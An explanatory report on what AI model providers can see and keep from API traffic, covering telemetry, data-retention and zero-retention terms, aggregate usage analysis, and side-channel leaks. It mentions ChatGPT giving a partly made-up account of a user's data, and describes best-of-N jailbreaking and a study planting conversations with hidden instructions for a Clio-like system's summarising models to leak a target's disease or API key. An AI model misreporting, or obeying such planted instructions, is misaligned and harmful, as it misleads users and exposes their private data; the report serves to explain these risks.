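# What AI model providers learn from API traffic, and what it means for oversight

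## What is API telemetry, and who knows what about whom?

API telemetry is the records that a company running an AI model can create from the requests other companies' software sends to it. These requests go through an application programming interface (API), which lets a program send text, images or files in an agreed format and receive the model's answer the same way. Most businesses that sell AI products pay a model provider such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google for access to a large model instead of training their own. These businesses are called downstream developers, and they are the provider's direct customers. The people and organisations that use their products are end users, and the provider usually does not know who they are.

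Ramzanali and Rajan (2026), in *AI Neutrality*, a policy paper from Vanderbilt University, describe the industry as a stack of four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. API telemetry arises where the top two layers meet, and only for some models. The developers of closed-weight models keep the model's numerical parameters private and sell access through an API, so every request passes through machines that the provider or its partner controls. Anyone can download an open-weight model. A law firm that runs one on its own servers sends nothing to the company that trained it. (If the firm rents the open model from a hosting company, the host is in a position to see the traffic instead.)

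### One request, from the lawyer to the model and back

Suppose a lawyer using a legal-drafting application selects a clause in a supply contract and asks for a version that favours the buyer. The application sends the provider that request along with the developer's own instructions to the model, probably the whole contract, perhaps a few template clauses from the law firm's files, and a key that identifies the developer's account. The provider's servers check the key, run the model on this input and return a draft. Sometimes the model first calls a tool, such as a search of the firm's old contracts. The application then runs the search and sends back the results with the conversation so far. One click by the lawyer can therefore produce several requests, each longer than the last.

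The lawyer sees a question and a draft. The developer can record nearly everything, including who the lawyer is, which document was open, the instructions, the model's answer, and whether the lawyer kept the draft. The provider can record whatever passes through the API and which account sent the request. The lawyer appears in the provider's records only if the text contains their name or the developer attaches an identifier.

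Cloud companies often resell access to AI models. For example, Harvey sells AI software to law firms, and its *Subprocessor List* (2026) names the outside companies that handle its customers' data. The AI providers on the list include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (AWS). Customers that want their data processed outside the United States can use Anthropic's models through Amazon Bedrock or Google Vertex, the two clouds' model services. According to Harvey's *Subprocessor Update FAQs* (2025), Harvey added these options because its engineers found that Google's and Anthropic's models did better in certain contexts.

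What the model provider receives when a reseller is involved depends on the deal between them:

- Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models itself on its Azure cloud and states that customers' prompts and outputs are not available to OpenAI.
- For Anthropic's Claude models, which Microsoft sells through the same service, Microsoft describes the opposite arrangement: Anthropic runs the model and is the data processor.
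- On Bedrock, AWS may keep and review the text that customers send to certain models, but according to AWS's *Data retention* it does not share that text with the model provider.

So Anthropic receives a customer's text when the customer uses a Claude model through one reseller, but not when they use the same model through another. The terms also change quickly. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that in June 2026, Bedrock customers could use that model only if they agreed to send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic. AWS now describes that setting as a legacy mode that shares nothing.

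### Logs, traces and metrics

Telemetry is a general term in software engineering. OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer*, from an open standard for such records, defines it as data emitted from a system and its behaviour. It usually takes three forms, for which OpenTelemetry's *Signals* gives one-line definitions. Applied to the lawyer's request, with invented figures, they might look like this:

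- A log is a recording of an event. "14:03:07, account 8812, request refused, rate limit exceeded" is a log entry.
- A trace is the path of one request through a system. It might show that the key check took 4 milliseconds, a safety filter 30 milliseconds, the model's first pass two seconds and its second pass, after the search, another five.
- A metric is a measurement taken while the system runs, for instance that account 8812 sent 41,000 requests today with a median length of 9,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models read and providers bill).

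These records exist mainly to keep a service working and to help engineers find where it is slow, but some are more relevant to oversight. *OpenAI's Telemetry*, an essay that argues for using telemetry in AI governance, gives the example of guardrail logs. These record which content filter fired during a conversation, what kind of violation it found and what the system did next.

The developer can also keep its own records of API calls. Under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, the software that calls a model records each call on the caller's side as one step in a trace. The developer and the provider may therefore each have a separate record of the same request.

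### Content and metadata

Content consists of the prompts, instructions, files, tool results and model outputs exchanged through the API. Metadata is other information about a request, such as the account, time, length, model and network address. *Monitoring Misuse for Accountable 'Artificial Intelligence as a Service'* (Javadi, Cloete and colleagues, 2020) made this distinction for an earlier generation of AI services, which recognised faces or translated text. It classed input images and detected faces as content, and details such as the start time, the client's network address, the input size and the computing resources used as metadata.

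The distinction matters because a provider that charges by usage has to count that usage, but it doesn't have to keep the text it processes. Javadi and colleagues found that Amazon, Microsoft and Google all charged by usage for their image services, which already requires some monitoring, if only for billing. OpenTelemetry's conventions make a similar distinction on the developer's side. Tools that record prompts and answers must let the developer switch that recording off, partly because end users may type in sensitive information. How long providers keep each kind of record, and for which customers, varies by contract.

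For a chat or an agent, content also includes more than the word "prompt" suggests. OpenTelemetry has a field for the chat history that a program sends to the model, and its example includes a user's question about the weather in Paris and the model's call to a weather tool. In the legal case, the equivalent field could hold the contract, the firm's precedents and the developer's carefully tuned instructions.

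Javadi and colleagues list a kind of record that falls between the two, "derived data", meaning whatever a provider computes from the raw traffic, such as a statistical picture of a customer's typical use. If a provider's software labels the lawyer's request "contract drafting, low risk", it had to read the text to produce that label, even though the label is not the text itself. A provider that promises to delete prompts and outputs may still keep the label.

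### Four gaps

A provider knows things about a developer's business that the developer's rivals do not. A competing legal start-up can study the drafting application's website and perhaps buy a subscription. The provider can also see how fast the application's traffic is growing, which models it uses for which jobs and, where the provider handles the content, the instructions that make the product work. But if a developer spreads its requests over several providers, as Harvey can, each provider sees only part of its traffic.

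The developer knows more than the provider about users and results. It knows what the law firm pays, whether the lawyer accepted the clause and whether the firm renewed its contract. It also knows what the application is for, which can be hard for the provider to tell. Javadi and colleagues point out that one customer may use an object-recognition service in a warehouse while another uses it for video surveillance. Providers sometimes have to ask customers what they are doing with a service. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, the company may write to a customer for information about its use when automated checks find a possible violation.

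End users find it harder to know which companies handle their data. A lawyer who uses Harvey can find the list of companies that might handle a document, but the list doesn't show which of them handled a particular document. The brand is not a reliable guide either, since Google's *Big Sur AI Subprocessors* (2025) names OpenAI and Microsoft Azure as companies that run language models for a Google product. Most end users probably never look at such lists, but the lists themselves don't show how many do.

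Governments and independent researchers can see the provider's or the developer's records only if a company gives them access. Individuals have trouble getting even their own. *OpenAI's Telemetry* describes a request to ChatGPT for the usage data that OpenAI held on the author's account. ChatGPT gave a detailed answer, but at least part of it appears to have been made up. OpenAI's official export contained the raw conversations but not the processed telemetry. The essay argues that regulators ignore what companies already measure, and it is one of several proposals for opening such records to outsiders.

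Outsiders have to estimate even the size of the market. *2026* (2026), a report from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, estimates that companies' spending on AI reached $177 billion a year by September 2026, up from $33 billion one year earlier. That total includes applications as well as API fees. Of the API fees, the report estimates that Anthropic received 55%, OpenAI 31%, Google 9% and everyone else 5%.

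The survey behind the report reached nearly 400 decision-makers at American companies, according to 岳 (2026), *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*, an article in a Chinese business daily. Other sources rank the providers differently. Menlo gave OpenAI 27% of API spending for 2025, whereas *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, from a16z, another venture capital firm, gave it about 56% of what companies spent on models. The two surveys probably don't measure quite the same thing, but a gap that wide means the ranking is uncertain, though the concentration of spending among a few providers is much less so.

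Revenue is also concentrated among a few customers. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, used spending records from business customers of the finance company Ramp and found that 1% of businesses account for 80% of the revenue going to OpenAI and Anthropic. Each provider could calculate the concentration among its own customers from its billing records.

### Why the gaps matter twice over

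Model providers increasingly sell applications as well as models, so their records could be commercially useful to them. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) recounts that in February 2026 Anthropic released specialised tools for legal and financial work, and shares in the legal-information companies RELX and Thomson Reuters fell. The developer of the drafting application may now be buying its model from a company that wants the same law firms as customers. Brookings calls this an inherent conflict of interest, because customers depend on an input that the provider also uses to compete with them.

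Brookings is mainly concerned that a provider will cut off or degrade a rival's access. Telemetry could also help a provider copy a rival's product. A provider that could see which clauses lawyers rework most, or which features bring them back every day, would have a good idea of what to build next, and the developer might never find out how the provider had chosen what to copy. The opportunity alone does not show that any provider has done this. Brookings also sees nothing wrong in principle with a company competing against its own customers, as long as access stays open, and it notes that developers can for now switch to another provider's model of similar quality.

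The other use is safety. Someone who wants to write thousands of fraudulent letters can do it through an ordinary application, whose developer may be careless, overstretched or complicit. The provider serves many applications at once and may be the only party able to notice the pattern, though a regulator with access to the same records might notice it too. Javadi and colleagues proposed this kind of monitoring because the alternative was, in their phrase, "running blind". One warning sign they suggested is an unusually high rate of requests to a face-recognition service, which could mean that someone is watching a whole population. Detecting it doesn't require access to the content of the requests.

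They caution that patterns of use often only suggest misuse, that monitoring may increase a provider's legal liability, and that customers may refuse it because their work is commercially sensitive. In that last case, the worry about competition becomes an obstacle to safety. Detecting misuse and learning about a customer's business can also start from the same number. When one account's requests jump tenfold in a week, the cause may be a fraud operation or a hit product, and the provider may have to look more closely at the customer's business to find out which.

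## What can a provider see and keep of one customer's traffic?

A model provider can see everything in any request that its own servers process. Encryption hides the text from anyone watching the network, but the provider has to decrypt it before the model can answer. What the provider may keep afterwards depends on the contract, the model and sometimes the API feature the developer used.

### What a request contains

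The main providers' APIs take broadly similar requests. The table breaks one down for the legal-drafting application, with invented details.

| Part of the request | Example | What the provider can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Account and key | The developer's account, with separate keys for testing and for the live product | Who pays, and how traffic divides between products |
| Time and network address | 14:03, from a data centre in Virginia | The application's busy hours and where its servers are, though not where the lawyer is |
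| Model and settings | A large model, set to high effort | Which jobs the developer finds hard enough to pay more for |
| Token counts | 2,500 in, 500 out | The cost, and roughly what kind of job it was |
| System prompt (the developer's standing instructions) | "List the defined terms before editing any clause" | How the product works |
| Tool definitions | A search of old contracts, a check of cross-references | The product's features, perhaps before their release |
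| Tool results | Three clauses from the firm's archive | The law firm's own material |
| Files | The supply contract as a PDF | Names, prices and terms of the firm's client |
| Output schema (the format the answer must follow) | Fields for liability cap and governing law | How the developer organises its data |
| End-user identifier (optional) | A random string | How many people use the product and how heavily, but usually not who they are |

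Anthropic's developer documentation page *API and data retention* covers most of these features, including tools, PDFs, output schemas and the effort setting. It also describes optional "user profiles", which hold metadata about a developer's end customers but no prompts or outputs. If a developer sends no such information, thousands of lawyers using its product may look to the provider like one busy account.

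Some developers also upload material that no end user typed. OpenAI offers services that store searchable collections of documents, adjust a model on a customer's own examples (fine-tuning) and run evaluations, which are sets of test questions with a way of scoring the answers. It keeps what these services store until the customer deletes it. The evaluations of a developer of legal software would show what it considers a good clause and, from the scores, where its product still fails. That information would probably be more useful to a would-be competitor than weeks of ordinary traffic.

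### One customer in numbers

Suppose the drafting application sends 40,000 requests a day, averaging 3,000 tokens each for input and output combined. That is 120 million tokens a day. (All figures in this example are illustrative.) If each request has 800 tokens of instructions and tool definitions, 1,700 tokens of contract text, search results and earlier conversation, and 500 tokens of new drafting, the provider processes 32 million tokens of instructions a day, 68 million of law firms' material and 20 million of drafts.

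The 32 million tokens of instructions are the same 800 tokens repeated 40,000 times, so someone would need only one request to copy them. The developer may have taken months to discover that the model makes fewer mistakes if it lists the defined terms first, and the provider receives that discovery in plain English. A run of requests from one session also shows the workflow: the application searches old contracts, drafts a clause, checks the cross-references and drafts again.

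The law firms' material has little to do with how the product works, but it is sensitive because it may contain prices, names or an unannounced merger. The firms' clients have the most to lose, and they may not know that the provider is involved.

Now suppose the provider keeps none of the text. Its billing system still has the 40,000 requests and the 120 million tokens:

- **Spending.** At an average price of $5 per million tokens, the developer spends $600 a day, or about $219,000 a year.
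- **Growth.** If the application sent 25,000 requests a day three months ago, its traffic has grown by 60% in a quarter.
- **Busy hours.** Traffic that climbs at nine in the morning in New York and nearly stops on Thanksgiving suggests American offices.
- **Choice of model.** If 34,000 requests go to a cheap model and 6,000 to an expensive one, the developer has probably sorted its tasks into easy and hard, and the provider knows the proportions.

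If each request carried a random identifier for the end user, the provider could also count the users. If it saw 2,000 identifiers across 40,000 requests in a day, the average lawyer would have made 20 requests that day.

A provider could tell from these numbers that this customer has found a market, and could often tell which one from the name on the account. It could learn more by comparing many customers' figures. This customer's numbers wouldn't be enough to build a drafting tool, though.

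### What size and timing alone can reveal

Metadata can sometimes also reveal the topic of a conversation. In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested this on the encrypted traffic of AI chat services. They considered an attacker who can record the traffic but not decrypt it, such as an internet provider, a government or someone on the same café WiFi. A model provider has no use for this attack because it already has the text, but the study is relevant because the attacker has only metadata.

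The attack relies on answers being sent in pieces. A model produces its answer one token at a time, and most services send each token, or a small batch, as soon as it is ready. An encrypted packet is about as long as the text inside it plus a constant, so an observer can record a sequence of packet sizes that reflects the length of the text, along with the pauses between packets. Answers on the same topic tend to use similar words, and McDonald and Bar Or suspected that this would leave a recognisable pattern.

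The researchers had a language model write 100 versions of one question, whether money laundering is legal. They sent each version 100 times to each of 28 commercial models, along with 11,716 unrelated questions from the website Quora, and recorded the encrypted replies. They then trained three kinds of classifier to tell the money-laundering conversations from the rest. They kept 20 of the 100 versions out of training, so a classifier could not succeed by memorising the wording.

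The main measure combines how many target conversations a classifier finds with how few false alarms it raises. A perfect score is 100%, and guessing scores about 50%. The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models. Google's models (82% to 84%) and Amazon's (71% to 78%) leaked less. Packet sizes usually mattered far more than timing. For Mistral's large model, one classifier scored 100% from sizes alone, while none scored above 65% from timing alone.

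McDonald and Bar Or also projected how the attack would do if only one conversation in 10,000 were about the target topic. For 17 models, they projected that an attacker could find 5% to 20% of the target conversations with no false alarms. But judging from the published numbers, each test included only about 2,300 unrelated questions, which is too few to show what would happen in 10,000. For an attacker who wanted to find half the target conversations, a single false alarm in such a test would cut the projected precision from 100% to 10.5%, exactly the figure for four of the models. McDonald and Bar Or themselves advise a conservative reading. The basic finding, that the topic leaves a trace in the packet sizes, doesn't depend on this projection.

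OpenAI and Microsoft responded by adding random padding to streamed answers, which lowered the score for one model from 97.5% to 92.9%. Sending tokens in groups of five lowered the score from 98.2% to 94.8% for a model that was unusually hard to protect, and worked better for most other models.

An ordinary billing log contains one total per request, not a packet-by-packet record, so a provider that kept only such totals would know much less than this attacker. Even so, McDonald and Bar Or cite earlier work in which the total length of an output gave clues to the language of a translation or the category a model had assigned to a text. A provider's promise to keep "only metadata" is therefore hard to judge without knowing how detailed the metadata is.

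### What the provider cannot see

The provider can only guess at what the developer knows about results and revenue. A request for a revision suggests that the first draft fell short, but if no request comes, the lawyer may have used the clause or given up on it. A developer that spends $600 a day on the model could be charging law firms $1,000 a day or $20,000. If traffic falls by a quarter overnight, the developer may have lost a large customer or moved one feature to another provider's model.

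Unofficial resellers further limit what a provider can see. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied "shadow APIs", services that sell access to models such as GPT-5 without the provider's permission, often to people in countries where the provider doesn't operate. Among papers with published code from two 2024 AI conferences, 92 projects called a language model's API, and 21 of those used at least one shadow API. The researchers then searched GitHub for the web addresses of these shadow APIs and eventually found 17 such services in the code of 187 papers.

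A shadow API sends its customers' requests under its own key. If those requests reach the official provider, the provider presumably sees one account whose traffic mixes medical questions, programming and benchmark tests from many unrelated people. The account holder may also be hard to identify, because 15 of the 17 services are run by individuals whose identity can't be verified. Eleven services use open-source software that manages API keys and routes requests, so one customer's requests might be spread over several accounts.

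Some requests may never reach the model that the customer paid for. Zhang and colleagues tested 24 model endpoints at three unofficial resellers, and 11 failed a test that identifies a model from its style of answering. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash got about 84% right through the official API and about 37% through the resellers. Such tests are probabilistic and can't prove which model answered. Papers with public code account for only a small part of API use, so the study doesn't estimate how much traffic goes through unofficial resellers overall.

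Providers can find it even harder to see how governments use their models. On 28 February 2026, a missile strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, killed at least 120 children. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026), American forces were using the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform from the software company Palantir that uses Claude and other AI tools to propose and rank targets. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, telling Bloomberg, "We don't know exactly how these models were used."

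Amodei also said Anthropic's principle was that a human makes the final decision, and that he thought the military had followed it. The Next Web found the two statements hard to reconcile, since a company that doesn't know how its model was used can't check whether the customer followed its principle. That seems right. Anthropic may have had good reasons to believe the military, but it was relying on the military's word.

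### What OpenAI and Anthropic may keep

OpenAI and Anthropic both promise not to train models on API customers' data unless the customer agrees. OpenAI's policy dates from 1 March 2023, and its *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* extends the promise to its business versions of ChatGPT. The promise covers only training, so a company could keep its promise and still look at a customer's traffic when deciding what to build, unless another term forbids that.

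By default, OpenAI keeps "abuse monitoring logs" for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or if OpenAI needs them to protect its services or other people. The logs may contain prompts, responses and labels from OpenAI's classifiers. OpenAI also stores data that some API features need to work. For example, its Responses API, a main route for new applications, keeps responses for at least 30 days unless the developer switches storage off.

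Anthropic has described its default data retention in two ways. In mid-2026, *How long do you store my organization’s data?* said that the company deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days, with exceptions. By December, its developer documentation said that it does not retain prompts and outputs by default, except for its most capable models. The policy may have changed in between, or the two pages may describe the same practice differently. A developer who needs to know can check the contract.

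Customers with stricter needs can ask for zero data retention (ZDR), under which the provider does not store prompts and outputs after processing them. Each company decides which customers get it. OpenAI also offers a milder option, Modified Abuse Monitoring, which keeps customers' text out of the abuse logs but lets features such as stored conversations keep working.

"Zero" has exceptions:

- If Anthropic's automated systems flag a session, the company may keep the inputs and outputs for up to two years, even for a ZDR customer.
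- OpenAI scans images for child sexual abuse material and keeps suspected images for manual review. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that American law requires it to report such material.
- Features that need storage fall outside the arrangement. At Anthropic, a batch of requests for later processing stays for 29 days and a file stays until the customer deletes it or it expires. Anthropic usually doesn't block a ZDR customer from using such a feature, so a developer could leave the arrangement by accident.
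- OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw ZDR from a particular customer for particular models, after written notice. In one version, which it limits to investigating or preventing severe risks, staff may then read text that its classifiers flag.

ZDR also covers only content. OpenAI defines "system data" as account data, metadata and usage data that contain no customer content, and says it uses them to manage and operate its services. The category includes usage statistics, analytics, billing information and output schemas. The drafting application's list of contract terms to extract could therefore count as system data, even though it describes part of the product. This definition comes from OpenAI's rules on where it stores data, which allow system data to leave the region a customer has chosen. Anthropic also treats schemas separately. It may cache them for up to 24 hours after their last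 use, and it warns health-care customers not to put patients' details in them.

ZDR therefore only partly addresses a developer's worries about competition. The provider no longer stores the 800 tokens of instructions or the firms' contracts, but it still knows the $600 a day, the 60% growth and the split between cheap and expensive models.

### Who holds the logs when a cloud sells the model

Which company handles a Claude customer's text depends on the reseller, and sometimes on which of the reseller's products the customer buys. For example, Google Cloud sells Claude through two services. Google manages one and is its data processor, the company that handles data on the customer's behalf. Anthropic manages the other and processes its data under the same retention policy as Anthropic's own API.

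Similarly, on Amazon's cloud, Amazon is the processor for Bedrock, but Anthropic is the processor for a separate product called Claude Platform on AWS. A customer with zero data retention (ZDR) at one company does not automatically have it at another, because each processor has its own terms.

### Anthropic's rule of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, without a ZDR option. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* stated that the company would retain prompts and outputs for 30 days on every platform that sold these models, and would do the same for later models of similar ability. The rule changed nothing for consumer accounts or for business customers without ZDR, whose text Anthropic said it already retained. ZDR customers could keep ZDR for older models and turn on retention for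 a single workspace to use the new ones there.

Anthropic argued that some attacks only become visible across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping the model will answer one. Each version may look like a harmless failure by itself. Anthropic also mentioned state-sponsored espionage and campaigns to steal data and extort its owners. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026), which Anthropic published that September, added the theft of business customers' login credentials, which is hard to notice without knowing what a customer's normal traffic looks like. VKTR reported that Anthropic also said at the launch that retention would reduce false alarms, and that it would use the data only for safety, not for training.

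Under the June notice, Anthropic employees could read a conversation only if the company's systems had flagged it for potential serious harm or if the customer had asked in writing. Only a small group of approved reviewers had this access. Their software prevented them from copying or downloading the text, and a tamper-proof log recorded every access. Anthropic would delete the data after 30 days unless it was part of a safety investigation or the law required the company to keep it.

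By late October the wording was looser in places. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* allows human review of content flagged for "potential harm", without the word "serious", and omits the sentence about copying and downloading. The exception to deletion now covers anything the automated systems have flagged, whether or not it is part of an investigation. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which lists the models under the rule, gives the retention period as "at least 30 days". Anthropic's practice may not have changed, but the published text gives customers a weaker assurance than it did in June.

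Customers objected quickly. Reuters, citing The Verge, reported on 10 June that Microsoft was limiting its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the rule. According to Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees*, Microsoft worried that Anthropic's systems might flag a conversation containing customer data or company secrets, and that an investigation would then expose that information to a rival. Microsoft resells Anthropic's models and also competes with Anthropic, so it had the same concern a small legal developer might have, but with far more bargaining power.

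Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* pointed out that the rule overrode agreements companies had already negotiated. If a company with a ZDR contract used one of the new models, the ZDR terms no longer applied to that traffic, and the company could not opt out.

Anthropic later said that most of the customers it had heard from in regulated industries understood the safety argument, but many found it difficult to use a model that retained their data. A bank or law firm that lets another company store sensitive data may have to notify all its clients and change its contracts with them. Some customers also work under rules about who may see certain information, such as privileged legal documents or reports on drug safety, and they considered even a careful reviewer at Anthropic an outsider.

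OpenAI used the dispute to set itself apart, announcing on 19 August that it would keep offering ZDR for its most advanced models, with a new system for detecting misuse across requests without its staff seeing the text. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's approach. OpenAI also criticised unnamed providers whose retention requirements conflicted with customers' security obligations. The two companies do differ, but less than the announcement suggests, because OpenAI's terms let it withdraw ZDR from individual customers for particular models.

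The rule still applied to six Claude models in late November 2026, including the newest, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but Anthropic had softened it by then. It was testing a way for customers to hold the logs themselves. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that this had reached public beta. In the meantime, Anthropic let eligible organisations use the Fable models with ZDR.

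That temporary option covers an organisation's internal applications. A bank that uses Fable for its staff might qualify. Because the developer of the drafting application sells to other companies, it could offer its law firm customers ZDR on these models only under terms agreed with Anthropic, which also sells legal tools.

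## What do providers learn from traffic in aggregate?

A provider that sorts millions of requests by subject can see what work people give to AI and which kinds of work are growing. No single customer's traffic contains that information. Nobody could read this much text, so providers have language models read and sort it. Of the tools that do this, Anthropic's Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, has the most detailed public description. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the tool and reports tests of its accuracy and privacy.

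### From conversations to a map

Anthropic first used Clio on consumer chats, but the lawyer's request for a clause that favours the buyer can serve as an example (the details are invented):

1. Clio extracts "facets", which are attributes of each conversation. Ordinary code counts the simple ones, such as the number of turns. A model works out the others, such as what the user wants done, under instructions to leave out private details. The lawyer's request might become "redraft a supply-contract clause to favour the buyer".
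2. Another model turns that sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that works like a position on a map. Sentences with similar meanings get nearby positions.
3. An algorithm called k-means divides the positions into k groups, or clusters. It places k centres, assigns each conversation to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its cluster, and repeats until the clusters settle. The lawyer's request probably lands near requests about leases and employment contracts.
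4. Clio drops any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
5. A larger model reads a sample of the sentences in each remaining cluster and writes a title and a short summary, again leaving out private details. The title here might be "Draft and revise commercial contracts".
6. A model reads the summaries and removes any cluster whose summary still contains private information.

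Clio then arranges thousands of clusters into a hierarchy, so an analyst can start at "legal work" and go down to contract clauses. The analyst sees titles, summaries and counts, but not the conversations. In 2024, a run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81. At that rate, a million would cost less than $500, so a provider could afford to repeat the analysis every day.

To test accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues had a model write 19,476 artificial chats on known topics, in several languages. Clio put 94% of them in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Artificial chats are probably tidier than real ones, though. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that two runs on the same data produce different clusters, and that about 10% of real conversations cover several topics but get only one label. The accuracy figures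 also apply only to topics, and nobody tested in 2024 how well Clio judges a user's mood or Claude's behaviour. Anthropic says Clio's descriptions tend to make problems sound worse than they are.

To test privacy, Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on 5,000 real conversations and found no private information in the final clusters. They defined private information broadly, to include anything that could identify a small group or a 15-person business. But the test used ordinary conversations, and nobody was trying to make Clio leak private information.

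### What the business traffic contains

In September 2025 Anthropic began publishing figures on API traffic in its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* of January 2026 (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account. It draws on a million API records and a million conversations from the Claude.ai chat service, all from one week in November 2025. Each API record is a single request and its answer, sometimes from the middle of a longer session. Claude matched the records to tasks in O*NET, a US government database of what people do in each occupation, and answered further questions about them.

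| Share of the sample | API | Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Related to work | 74% | 46% |
| Computer and mathematical tasks (mostly coding) | 52% | 36% |
| Office and administrative tasks | 15% | 8% |
| Education tasks | 4% | 16% |
| User hands over the task with little back-and-forth | 64% | 32% |
| Claude judges that it completed the task | 49% | 67% |

The coding share depends on the counting method, and another chapter of the same report puts it at 46% for the API. Fixing software errors alone accounted for one in ten API records. Some categories are narrow enough to describe a specific type of product. Personalised sales emails to other businesses made up 0.47% of the API sample, or about 4,700 records, and invoice-processing systems made up 0.24%.

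Claude made these classifications itself. Appel and colleagues checked the new classifications for API traffic on internal and artificial data, not on customers' requests, and describe them as right in direction but not exact. The low success rate may be partly due to the sampling, because a user can't ask for a correction within a single exchange.

For the March 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) repeated the exercise with a week of traffic from February. The ten most common tasks made up 33% of API traffic, up from 28% in August 2025. Two kinds of automated work had at least doubled their share in three months. One was sales outreach, such as finding potential business customers and drafting emails to them. The other was trading, including monitoring markets and proposing investments.

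In the newest edition, from June 2026, Anthropic (2026) samples conversations every day and can follow usage by the hour. Recipe requests peak at 6 p.m., and on 14 April, the day before the American filing deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May. The edition also breaks out API traffic by month. For a survey of about 9,700 users, Anthropic linked each person's answers to a sample of their sessions, so it could compare what people expect from AI with what they do with it.

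OpenAI's study *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) covers its chat product, so it gives little idea of what developers do through the API. According to *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026), OpenAI's software first removes personal details and then sorts the chats with five classifiers, each with a fixed list of up to 333 labels. OpenAI publishes only results that combine data from at least 100 users. Private details are less likely to slip into output from a fixed list than into Clio's free-form summaries, but a fixed list can't reveal a use that nobody thought to include.

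### The view from the middle

OpenRouter passes developers' requests on to many providers, so it can see which models developers choose when they have a choice, which no single provider can see. a16z's *The State of AI* says that OpenRouter serves more than five million developers and routes traffic to over 300 models from more than 60 providers. OpenRouter's *The 2025 State of AI Report* says that, for a joint study, OpenRouter and a16z analysed metadata from more than 100 trillion tokens over a year. That is roughly 2,300 times the annual traffic of the drafting application in the earlier example.

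*State of AI* (Aubakirova, 2026), the research paper that reports the results, concludes that use "in the wild" is "complex and multifaceted". The data are probably more useful to an investor or a model provider than that summary suggests. When the drafting application moves a feature from an Anthropic model to a Google model, Anthropic sees only a fall in traffic, but OpenRouter can see the switch from metadata alone if it carries both models' traffic. However, OpenRouter can't see traffic from developers who buy directly from a provider or through a cloud company, and its customers probably switch models more readily than most developers.

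### Whose traffic is missing

The absence of ZDR customers is probably the most important gap in maps based on content. If Anthropic stores none of a bank's prompts, it has none to sample later. The Clio paper explicitly excluded ZDR customers, along with all other business and API customers. Appel and colleagues say that their analysis of the API sample in the Economic Index is consistent with Anthropic's contracts, which presumably means that the sample excludes ZDR customers too.

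This would probably make the published shares understate finance, medicine and law, because the customers most likely to ask for ZDR are banks, hospitals, law firms and others with confidential data. Outsiders can't tell by how much without knowing what share of Anthropic's traffic is under ZDR. A provider could avoid the gap by keeping labels instead of text, if the contract allowed it. ZDR customers still appear in maps based on metadata.

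The API sample also leaves out Claude traffic that goes through Amazon Bedrock and Google Vertex, as Anthropic notes in the March edition, so it may underrepresent large companies that buy AI through their existing cloud contracts. It does include Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent, which made up a large part of the sample by February. Some of this "business traffic" therefore comes from a product that Anthropic sells itself. Claude Code also splits a job into many small requests, each counted as a separate record, so a share of records is not a share of customers, jobs or money.

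### Getting private details back out

The 2024 privacy test did not include an attacker, but a study by Annamalai and colleagues for NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, did. They built a local copy of Clio rather than using Anthropic's system, and fed it 1,000 public chats plus one artificial chat about a medical problem. The attacker knew the target's age, gender and one symptom, and tried to learn which disease the target had from a list of 47.

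The attacker plants conversations that resemble the target's, so that Clio groups them with the target's. They contain hidden instructions for the models that write the summaries. They also count towards the minimum cluster size, so a cluster can reach the minimum with only one real person in it.

The researchers repeated the attack on 100 artificial chats, running their copy of Clio on four families of models. Guessing from the known facts alone gave the right disease 22% of the time. The last column of the table covers only cases in which the attacker found an answer in the summaries rather than guessing. Those answers were right at least 98% of the time.

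| Models running the copy of Clio | Right disease, best attack | Disease read from the summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 81% | 65% |
| Gemma | 44% | 19% |
| Llama | 42% | 20% |
| Claude | 39% | 17% |

The study's headline figure of 65% comes from Alibaba's Qwen models, which Clio's instructions were not designed for. The 17% for Claude is a better guide to Anthropic's system, but it comes from a small sample. With Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, the rate fell from 26% among 1,000 chats to 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. A real run may cover a million chats, so the risk to any one person is probably low, but a few people could still have their illness exposed with near certainty.

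Business secrets can leak in the same way. In a second test, the target asked for help with an app and included a secret API key. With Claude models, the attacker recovered the key in 56 of 100 cases. The test chats included a request for the model to reproduce the key exactly, which probably made the leak more likely.

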